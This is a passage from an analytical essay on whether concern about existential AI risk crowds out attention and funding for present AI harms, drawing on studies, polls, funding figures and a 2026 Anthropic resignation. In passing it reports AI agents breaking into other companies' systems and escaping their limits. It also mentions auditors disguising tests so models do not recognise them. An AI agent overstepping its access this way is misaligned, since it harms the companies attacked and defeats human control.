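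Sætra and Danaher reject the idea that taking one risk seriously means neglecting another. They don't really reject ranking, since a chart like this exists to help people set priorities. Taking a risk seriously also doesn't always mean acting on it. Directors can decide to tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

Sætra and Danaher also separate the assessment of a risk from the politics of risk. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely an event is and how bad it would be. The politics of risk concerns what happens when people talk about a risk, including who gains influence and whose vision of the future starts to look inevitable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might still object when AI executives publicise it, because the publicity helps the executives shape the law, while someone who thinks the chance is close to zero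 might not mind the publicity.

This distinction helps explain much of the quarrel since 2023. When critics say that extinction talk benefits the industry, a safety researcher doesn't answer them by estimating the probability of extinction, and critics don't refute such an estimate by questioning the forecaster's motives.

Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that the distinction won't reconcile everyone. Some critics think that measuring risks is political, because somebody has to choose which ones to measure. Sætra and Danaher doubt that people who trace the movement's ideas to eugenics, as Gebru does, would work with its members to fill in a chart. They see a "perhaps slim" chance that the two sides could still cooperate on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

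### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Writers on existential risk usually have a sudden event in mind, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a society can no longer absorb a shock. An event that a healthier society would have survived could then cause its collapse.

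Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, takes her account of the process from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The process starts with a local disturbance, such as an error in one trading program. The disturbance spreads to other systems that rely on the affected one. The effects then amplify one another, as when falling prices cause other programs to sell, which lowers prices further. Finally, the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

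She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and mass surveillance has made people afraid to dissent. Criminals can take over badly secured household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

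If this could happen, someone who works on manipulation or surveillance is also reducing existential risk, even if that isn't their aim. But an attack that blacked out three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the argument holds only if there is reason to believe that a healthy society would recover and the weakened one would not. This is plausible, since people who trust their government are more likely to follow its instructions in an emergency, but a scenario can't show how large the difference would be.

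Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months. The same example counts against her, because most economies recovered and scientists had vaccines within a year. It is much harder to argue that a collapse would be permanent than that it would be terrible. She mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which is easier to believe.

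Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. But she admits that researchers still have to work out which warning signs would show that a society was near a threshold. Until they do, a funder can't tell whether reducing a particular harm makes a collapse noticeably less likely.

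The argument from accumulative risk also gives some present harms more weight than others. Software that destroys trust in elections probably weakens a society more than a lender's model that overcharges women, though the women have just as good a claim to fair treatment. People who oppose discrimination as a matter of duty should therefore be careful about using this argument, because it would give no reason to stop biased lending if such lending did nothing to bring a collapse closer.

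When Kasirzadeh asks for "equal attention", she means that researchers should study how social harms build up as seriously as they study the failure of a superintelligent system. She isn't asking for equal spending on every present harm. She also thinks the two routes to catastrophe need different institutions. Preventing a sudden takeover would require central control of advanced AI, rather like the control of nuclear weapons, while managing accumulative risk would require many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they see, as financial regulators do. She believes governments can have both.

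### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less comfortable with central control. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also expect people to stay in control of it.

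On this view, AI amplifies problems that societies already have. An employer who wants to squeeze more work out of staff can use AI to monitor them, and a government that wants to silence its opponents can use AI to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor say their concerns roughly match accumulative risk, except that they worry less about attackers and more about "the current path of capitalism", and they doubt that the result would be existential.

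They also rank the risks. They write that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and entrenched discrimination become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. But they don't expect evidence to settle the argument between their view and the fear of superintelligence, so they want governments to prefer policies that would help whichever view is right. Central to these policies is resilience, which is a society's ability to take a shock and keep its essential functions going. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week will cope better with a cyberattack, whether it comes from a criminal gang, a hostile state or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control.

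Many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend should appeal to both sides, including more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers and a free press. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, they credited effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness, although they reject the movement's arguments about existential risk from AI. They cited a 2019 report which estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for one or two dollars per person per year. Governments have ignored most of the recommendations that at least eleven high-level panels have made since the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

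In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is reasonable to believe that policymakers are "drastically underinvesting" in protection against AI risks. Narayanan was more optimistic in the slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, where he summed up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

Policies that suit both sides cannot settle every disagreement. Governments could try to keep powerful AI in few hands, through licences, export controls or a ban on openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. It would also leave many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw could expose them all. They would rather encourage competition and open release, but they concede that these might make a superintelligent system harder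 to control, a tension they call "inescapable".

They recommend cautiously favouring openness for now and being ready to change course. That is sensible for most policies, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a government that follows their advice is betting that AI will turn out to be normal.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, challenges the reasoning behind that bet. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show AI is like earlier technologies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are one reason to doubt the comparison with electricity. But better computer security would help against such agents whether or not AI is a normal technology, so even people who reject the comparison can accept much of the advice about resilience.

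In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against extraordinary government intervention in an essay featured in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to Stephen Downes, a blogger who doesn't really agree with them, they object that such interventions restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. None of these objections applies to an ordinary law against sexual deepfakes. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, likewise says that Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't extend to laws on "here-and-now harms". In practice, then, their view is closer to putting present harms first than their search for common policies might suggest.

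### How far apart the researchers are

The two fields have many problems in common, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that 83.1% of collaborations are between people in the same field. Roytburg and Miller got this figure by mapping who wrote papers with whom, using the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics that their search found.

More than four-fifths of collaborations stay within one field, which seems odd given another of the study's results. The study labelled authors by searching their papers for words from a safety list and an ethics list. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used words from both lists and counted as "mixed".

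The 83.1% figure probably leaves out the mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. These percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if only collaborations among authors labelled purely "safety" or purely "ethics" are counted. So Roytburg and Miller seem either to have excluded the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to a side. If they excluded them, the 83.1% describes only 2,236 of the 4,564 people.

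The separation between those 2,236 people would still be real. If they had chosen their co-authors at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. But "mixed" is also a loose label. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a researcher could be labelled mixed without being interested in the other field. There are probably two fairly separate groups with a large and poorly defined population between them.

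Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 15.0% of pairs in which both people worked on ethics, so by that measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

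Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than who co-wrote them. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions, or with the tension between the fields. They gave it a second score, on the same scale, for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Treating scores of 3 or 4 as high and lower scores as low gave four modes of engagement.

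| Mode | Engages with the other field | Combines their concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | A lot | 72 |
| Critical bridging | A lot | A lot | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | A lot | Little | 32 |

Researchers coexist when they cover fairness in one chapter and loss of control in another without asking how the two affect each other. They bridge the fields when they ask whose values a safety method builds into a model, and they confront the other field when they argue that fear of extinction merely hides present harms. Confrontation was rare in both fields, but ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

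Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't distinguish refusal from having no reason to engage. An engineer who writes about making image classifiers more reliable has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics but still counts as disengaged, as do the many researchers who cite the other field in passing. By a stricter test, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

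The scores came from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the researchers checked 272 of them. Agreement between their own scores and the model's was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then read the model's reasons where the scores differed, and changed their scores when they found those reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

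They also checked only 100 of the papers the model had labeled disengaged. Even if all 100 labels had been correct, the model could still have mislabeled 3% of the rest. That would be about 100 papers, which would barely change the 95.4% figure but would add substantially to the 163 papers in the other three modes. The finding that most papers ignore the other field is therefore much more reliable than any comparison between the rarer modes.

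Both pairs of researchers want the fields to cooperate more, but neither study shows how much harm the separation between them does. Researchers may be missing easy opportunities, or they may have looked at the other field and found little they could use.

### Two kinds of audit

Independent audits are among the most promising opportunities for AI safety and AI ethics researchers to work together. An auditor from outside the company tests an AI system and reports how the system behaves, so people don't have to rely on the company's own account. But the two fields usually test for different things. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers mostly use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a dangerous failure, while ethics researchers examine how a system treats people where it is in use.

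Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to process 50,000 loan applications a year. A fairness auditor needs the bank's real decisions, so she can't finish her work before the agent starts. She compares approval rates for similar applicants and interviews people whom the bank turned down. A gap of two percentage points between men and women would be a serious finding, even if each decision looked reasonable on its own. She will want to publish it so that applicants can challenge their refusals and the bank has to compensate them.

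Before a model's release, an auditor concerned with catastrophic risk would go to the company that built it. He wants to test the underlying model without its usual safeguards, to learn what it could do if they failed. Average behavior hardly matters to him. If the agent breaks into another company's computers once in 50,000 attempts, that one attempt is his main finding. He may need to keep the details secret, because publishing a method of attack would help attackers. He also wants the power to delay the release, since compensation would come too late.

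A law written for an auditor who reviews a bank's decisions about applicants could fail one who examines a developer's AI model before release, and vice versa. If the law covers only the bank, nobody will examine the model before release, and if it covers only the developer, nobody will see the bank's decisions. Requiring every report to be public would suit the bank's auditor but not the model's. Allowing only people with security clearance to take part would exclude the rejected applicants the bank's auditor wants to interview.

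People working on present harms and people working on other AI risks still need many of the same things, including a legal right to see records, protection from lawsuits, and income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Both also need tests that a model won't recognise as tests.

Another reason for the two fields to work together is that fixing one problem can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that training a model to be both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. Separate auditors might each approve a change that made the other's problem worse. Yet researchers who bridge the two fields rarely work on this kind of engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged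 ones.

### When the money runs out

The main objection to all three arguments is that a fixed budget forces a choice even when remedies overlap. Suppose a government gives an audit office £10 million a year. The office spends £4 million on things all its work needs, such as lawyers, secure computers and access to company records. Each fairness audit of a bank or an employer costs a further £300,000, and each test of a new frontier model costs a further £1.5 million. With the remaining £6 million, the office can carry out twenty fairness audits, four frontier tests, or ten audits and two tests.

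Cooperation has left the director with £6 million. Two separate offices would have had only £2 million between them, because each would have had to spend £4 million before testing anything. But she must still decide how to spend the money. If she divides it equally because she would rather not rank the two, that is also a choice, and she owes a reason to the people who lose by it.

The best reply is that she can rank projects, as she must, without ranking the fields. The first frontier test may reveal much more than the fourth, and the first few fairness audits may uncover worse problems than the twentieth. She can therefore fund the most useful audits of each kind, even if she thinks one kind of harm is far more serious overall. When she considers shared work, such as finding better ways to disguise tests, she should count the benefits to both fields. Such a project might be only the second-best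 choice for each field and still be the best use of the money.

Sætra and Danaher add that people should ask how scarce the resources are before assuming that one side must lose. The government could make companies pay for their own audits through a fee to the office, which would ease the shortage of money. It wouldn't immediately ease a shortage of people who can test advanced models, and each of them can do only one job at a time.

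Ranking projects one by one works less well for someone with strong views about the fields. A director who is confident that frontier tests could prevent billions of deaths will keep buying them until another test would be almost useless. A director who believes that the state owes every loan applicant a fair decision will pay for fairness audits until it has met that duty. A mixed programme makes most sense for a director who is unsure which view is right, because it protects her against being completely wrong.

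## Does one concern crowd out the other in public attention?

The distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk crowds out action on present harms. It usually assumes that the public has a fixed amount of attention, which isn't obvious. In June 2023, Meredith Whittaker called extinction warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that people were using to hijack attention from what regulation needs to solve. Others replied that people can care about more than one thing. Both are empirical claims, but for a long time hardly anyone on either side tested them.

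### Limited worry, limited space and shared alarm

Concern about one AI risk could crowd out concern about another if people have what psychologists sometimes call a "finite pool of worry", meaning that they become less anxious about other dangers as they become more anxious about one. Someone who starts to fear extinction would then become less concerned about biased hiring software, and surveys should show one worry falling as the other rises.

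Crowding out could also happen in the news. An editor with room for two stories about AI may run an interview about extinction and drop a report on deepfakes. Readers may be just as worried about deepfakes as before, but they will hear less about them. A survey of concern could miss this, so the evidence has to come from counting stories. In a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers wrote that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, which could turn a small shift into a large one. They were mostly worried that talk of extinction by AI would distract people from problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics.

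Alternatively, a warning about one AI risk may raise interest in the whole subject. Someone who hears an extinction warning on the radio may look up AI for the first time and end up reading about chatbots' effects on teenagers. A newspaper may hire its first AI reporter, who will move on to other AI stories once the panic is over. If so, attention to both kinds of harm should rise together.

A joint rise is weak evidence, though, because a popular new product can make people talk more about everything to do with AI. We would need to know how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. The answer also depends on whether one counts stories about present harms or measures their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper goes from ten AI stories a week to thirty after a warning, while its stories about present harms go from six to nine. Their share has halved, from 60%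 to 30%, but their number has risen by half. A campaigner who needs readers is better off, but one who needs to be at the top of a minister's list may not be, so it would be misleading to call the change simply a loss or a gain.

### What the headline experiments found

The best evidence on individual worry comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

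Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

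Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column shows whether the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

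| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
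| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the table's seven differences for immediate harm were also increases, whereas we would expect decreases if people had a fixed amount of worry. Most of these increases were small enough to be due to chance, so they are only a hint that worry about one kind of harm increases worry about the other.

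The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May. Reading about the end of humanity may well make a biased hiring tool seem less significant. The drop didn't recur in the larger June study, whose figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points among those participants is unlikely. The May drop may have been a fluke, or it may depend on differences between the studies. Half the May participants were British, for example, and each person in May rated only one statement of each kind, whereas people in June rated them all.

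Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they saw. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference if people give a high score to anything that sounds serious. That is a reason not to rely much on the impact ratings, including the one that fell.

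### What a survey experiment leaves out

Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following months of coverage. Someone who sees news stories about extinction from AI every day might grow more anxious about AI in general or get tired of the subject. Hoes and Gilardi also chose what each participant read, so their experiments couldn't test whether extinction stories push other stories out of the news.

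Participants who rate concerns don't have to choose between them. They can give bias and extinction eight out of ten each, but a voter who writes one letter to a politician has to pick a subject. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, and they asked whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those questions are closer to political action, but the article reports effects only for ratings.

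The article's title is therefore somewhat too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said the long-term discussion "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. Officials could overlook those harms even if the public still worried about them.

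### A first look from 2023

Before these experiments, in late 2023, Erich Grunewald examined whether that spring's extinction warnings had reduced interest in present harms. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, considered five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to AI ethics organisations, and the history of environmentalism. He found no clear sign of crowding out in policy or funding, though it was too early to expect much change in either.

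Search data are better evidence about attention. Grunewald compared search interest in fourteen topics, people and organisations before and after the spring of 2023, and found that interest in most of them had risen. He then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. For ten of the fourteen, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The effect was positive for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, and negative for "copyright" and "AI ethics".

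Grunewald mentions copyright as a possible exception but notes that the word covers much more than AI. The result for "AI ethics" is harder to dismiss, because the term names the field that was supposedly losing attention. The effect was small (about a tenth of a standard deviation), and searches for the term still rose substantially overall. With fourteen results, one or two could look meaningful by chance. Grunewald admits that the model probably leaves out other influences, so it can't support a firm conclusion in either direction.

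AI ethics advocates didn't gain Twitter followers any more slowly during the warnings, and Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained many around that time. This fits the idea that warnings about one AI risk draw attention to the others. But all three were publicly arguing against the warnings, and someone who follows Bender because she mocks extinction forecasts isn't necessarily interested in the harms of mortgage software. The dispute may have drawn attention to both sides without doing much for the people either side wants to protect.

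A common reply to the distraction argument compares AI to the environment, where people rarely complain that talk of climate catastrophe distracts from habitat loss. Grunewald finds this unconvincing because he thinks few environmentalists care only about current damage, and those who do sometimes make that complaint. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Its share of deaths has fallen over the past three decades, while concern about the climate grew, but it might have fallen faster if campaigners had talked less about the climate.

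*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown. As with air pollution, attention might still have grown more without the warnings about existential risk, so distraction remains possible. But the evidence does show that interest in present harms did not collapse after 2023.

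Grunewald came to think the question mattered less than it seemed. He argued that if people agreed on how large the risks were, they would stop arguing about distraction, because a real danger deserves attention and an imaginary one doesn't. That is mostly right, but people who agree completely about the risks could still disagree about publicity. Someone who takes both extinction and discrimination seriously needs to know whether a frightening campaign about one will draw public attention away from the other.

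### September 2026

Until recently, existential risk got too little news coverage to crowd out much else. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed coverage of AI in 27 countries and sorted the risks into six groups. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related ones. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

That baseline predates Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, which he announced in seven posts on X. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the posts had more than 110 million views by the next day. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), put the count at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement received when he left OpenAI in 2024. Views overstate the number of people reached, because the same person can see a post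 several times, but the difference is too large for repeat views to explain.

The story also spread well beyond X. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* lists interviews with Coxon on CNN, CBS and Fox News, an Instagram post by the singer Sheryl Crow, and a celebrity news site that asked Matt Damon about human extinction. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he called for external evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of development. He said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that the leaders of rival laboratories then agreed it was time to slow down, while China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

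Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that the media favour existential risk over better-grounded concerns. They say the news over the summer that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems produced only "a smattering of headlines", orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon later received. The difference doesn't surprise them, since hacks are in the news every day and these had done no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is visceral, and many people were shocked to learn that executives who thought it quite likely were still racing to build the technology.

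They are very probably right that Coxon got far more attention, though nobody seems to have published a count of news stories to show how much more. But one story can get more attention than another without taking attention away from it. The agent break-ins became public in July and August, before Coxon resigned, so his posts can't explain the thin coverage at the time. If anything, his resignation gave reporters a reason to return to the break-ins. Understanding AI cites the summer's "steady drumbeat" of news about uncontrolled agents to explain why people were ready to listen to him.

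Agents that escape their limits are a standard concern of AI safety, so the comparison also isn't really between present harms and catastrophic risk. To find out whether Coxon's warning crowded out AI ethics, someone would have to count stories about biased lending, deepfakes and companion chatbots before and after 8 September, and estimate how many there would have been without the warning. Only a month has passed, and no such count appears to exist. The warnings got some critics on the air, including Timnit Gebru on *Democracy Now!*, but they spent part of that time arguing about extinction.

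### Worried when asked

Polls can show whether the public's other worries about AI shrank as warnings about human survival spread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

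This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. The 53% should have been noticeably lower than the March figure if fear of extinction had replaced everyday worries, and higher if alarm had spread to everything about AI. A broad question about daily life could still hide changes that cancel out, such as more worry about jobs and less about privacy.

In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. This does not show that more people prioritize present harms, because human misuse also includes catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

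Other polls from the same weeks suggest that people hold several worries at once. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. These polls don't show that one worry caused another, and fear of losing a job isn't the same as concern about biased software. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI.

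### Named without prompting

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI combines high concern with very low salience, meaning that people express concern when asked about it but rarely name it as an important issue unprompted. They report that about half a percent of Americans in Gallup's polls name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of respondents named "Advancement of computers/technology" in both August and September 2026, up from less than half a percent from May to July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The September survey began about a week before Coxon resigned, so some people probably answered before they could have heard of him. It shows no sudden jump, but a later survey would be a fairer test. The category also includes technology other than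 AI, and someone worried about losing work to a machine might have answered "jobs" instead.

Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) shows how much the form of the question matters. In a survey that ended on 4 October, half of American adults said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but more were very concerned about every household cost on the list, including 74% about petrol and energy. People can say they are very concerned about many things at once, whereas naming AI unprompted as a problem means putting it ahead of worries such as rent.

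Most voters think so little about AI of any kind that concern about extinction is unlikely to crowd out concern about present harms. If only one person in a hundred names technology as a top concern, campaigners against biased software have more support to gain among the other ninety-nine than among people who worry about extinction. Competition is more plausible among the few people who deal with AI for a living, such as technology reporters and the officials who draft rules, though national polls would not detect it. A reporter who spends a month explaining forecasts of extinction can't spend that month investigating a lender's use of AI.

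### The reverse effect

Most complaints about distraction have come from critics of extinction talk, but Eliezer Yudkowsky feared that discussing ethics would distract from the technical work of preventing catastrophe. News about present harms could have that effect if it made AI look like ordinary faulty software. It could also draw attention to catastrophic risks, since people who see a company mishandle a chatbot for teenagers may trust it less with more powerful AI.

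Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could test whether reading about immediate risks affects concern about extinction, because one group read only about those risks. Their article charts that group's ratings for the June study, but the analysis in the text covers the effects of extinction headlines and doesn't estimate the reverse. Their data is public, so another researcher could estimate that effect without running a new survey.

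Outside the laboratory, Fortune (2026) suggests why Coxon's post spread when earlier resignations hadn't. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, data centres faced hardly any organised public opposition. Opposition became the majority view in February and March 2026, and by September, 77% of people in one survey worried that electricity rates would rise. On this account, people already angry about local data centre construction and their bills were readier to believe that AI companies were gambling with their lives.

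That would be a case of a present grievance increasing concern about catastrophe, but the only evidence for it is the timing. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, just as opinion on data centres was turning, and warned that "the world is in peril", but his warning didn't get the same attention as Coxon's. By September the public had also heard about AI agents escaping over the summer, and Coxon had put his message more bluntly, so higher electricity bills may have had little to do with the response to it.

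## Does one concern crowd out the other in money, research and law?

Crowding out is more plausible among funders and governments than among the public. People can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two groups, and an inspector can't spend the same afternoon at two companies. Even among funders and governments, one concern can crowd out the other only if the same people are choosing between the two kinds of work and have a more or less fixed amount of money or time to divide.

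More money for one concern does not have to mean less for the other. If a foundation that has supported civil rights groups for fifty years starts giving $5 million a year to groups that study biased software, researchers who study loss of control lose nothing, because the foundation would never have funded them. If a billionaire who pays for malaria nets becomes frightened of AI and moves $5 million to safety research, people at risk of malaria lose out, not AI ethics. If a parliament doubles its AI regulator's budget after a summer of public alarm about AI, both kinds of work may gain.

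### What donors would have funded otherwise

The biggest recent commitment on the ethics side came in October 2025, when Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, said the members support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, so not all the money will go to AI ethics as researchers usually understand it.

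The promise averages $100 million a year. The largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), spent about $50 million on the field in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. These figures don't show that ethics is now the richer field, because the $50 million is a secondhand estimate and Coefficient Giving has expanded since. In 2025 it launched a $40 million call for technical safety research alone, and it expected its giving on AI governance to keep growing in 2026, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI.

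Humanity AI has barely started spending. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that it announced its first $18.1 million in May 2026 but held back $10 million for a later open call. Another $3 million went to a programme on AI and civic life. The rest went to grantees, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, in grants of $500,000. Griffin counts twelve of these grants and Causeartist (2026) counts nine, though neither number quite fits the announced total.

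Few of these foundations would have funded work on catastrophic risk instead. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) describes their aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) notes that Ford is known for its social justice work and MacArthur for backing climate and criminal-justice reform. Without the AI effort, the money would probably have gone to causes like those. MacArthur is a partial exception, because it funded work on nuclear weapons for decades before winding that programme down in the early 2020s.

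Coefficient Giving is a better candidate for a shared pool, since it compares very different causes by how much good a grant would do. Its AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, was for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. A group that audits hiring software had little reason to apply. But Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving also offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. If it had never worried about catastrophe, it would more likely have spent the governance money on its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, than on fairness audits.

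In his review of late 2023, Erich Grunewald found no clear sign that AI ethics organisations were losing grants, and there is none in the sums announced since then. Staff time may be a tighter limit than money, because a donor can increase its budget faster than it can find more people able to judge proposals. In the notice about its governance call, Coefficient Giving said its staff would spend more of their time looking for important gaps themselves.

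### Public research budgets

A ministry's budget is closer to fixed. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's department also ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce bias, which awarded less than £500,000.

Cost explains part of the gap. Testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, whereas a fairness project may need only one research team and an employer's records. But cost probably doesn't explain all of a 200-to-one ratio, and ministers evidently cared more about advanced models. Fairness research might not have got the £100 million otherwise, since the government hadn't offered it anything like that sum before becoming worried about advanced AI.

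The US National Science Foundation has run two programmes worth about $20 million each, one on fairness in AI, started with Amazon in 2019, and one on safe machine learning, started with Open Philanthropy in 2023. Each partner added money that the foundation wouldn't otherwise have had. The foundation's own share came from its budget for research across computer science, so any work it displaced could have been in an unrelated field such as databases.

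### Britain's institute drops bias

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest example of an organisation that covered both kinds of risk and then dropped one. Its main job was to test for dangers such as help with chemical weapons and loss of human control, but Meyer (2025) notes that it also worked partly on societal risks, including misinformation and bias.

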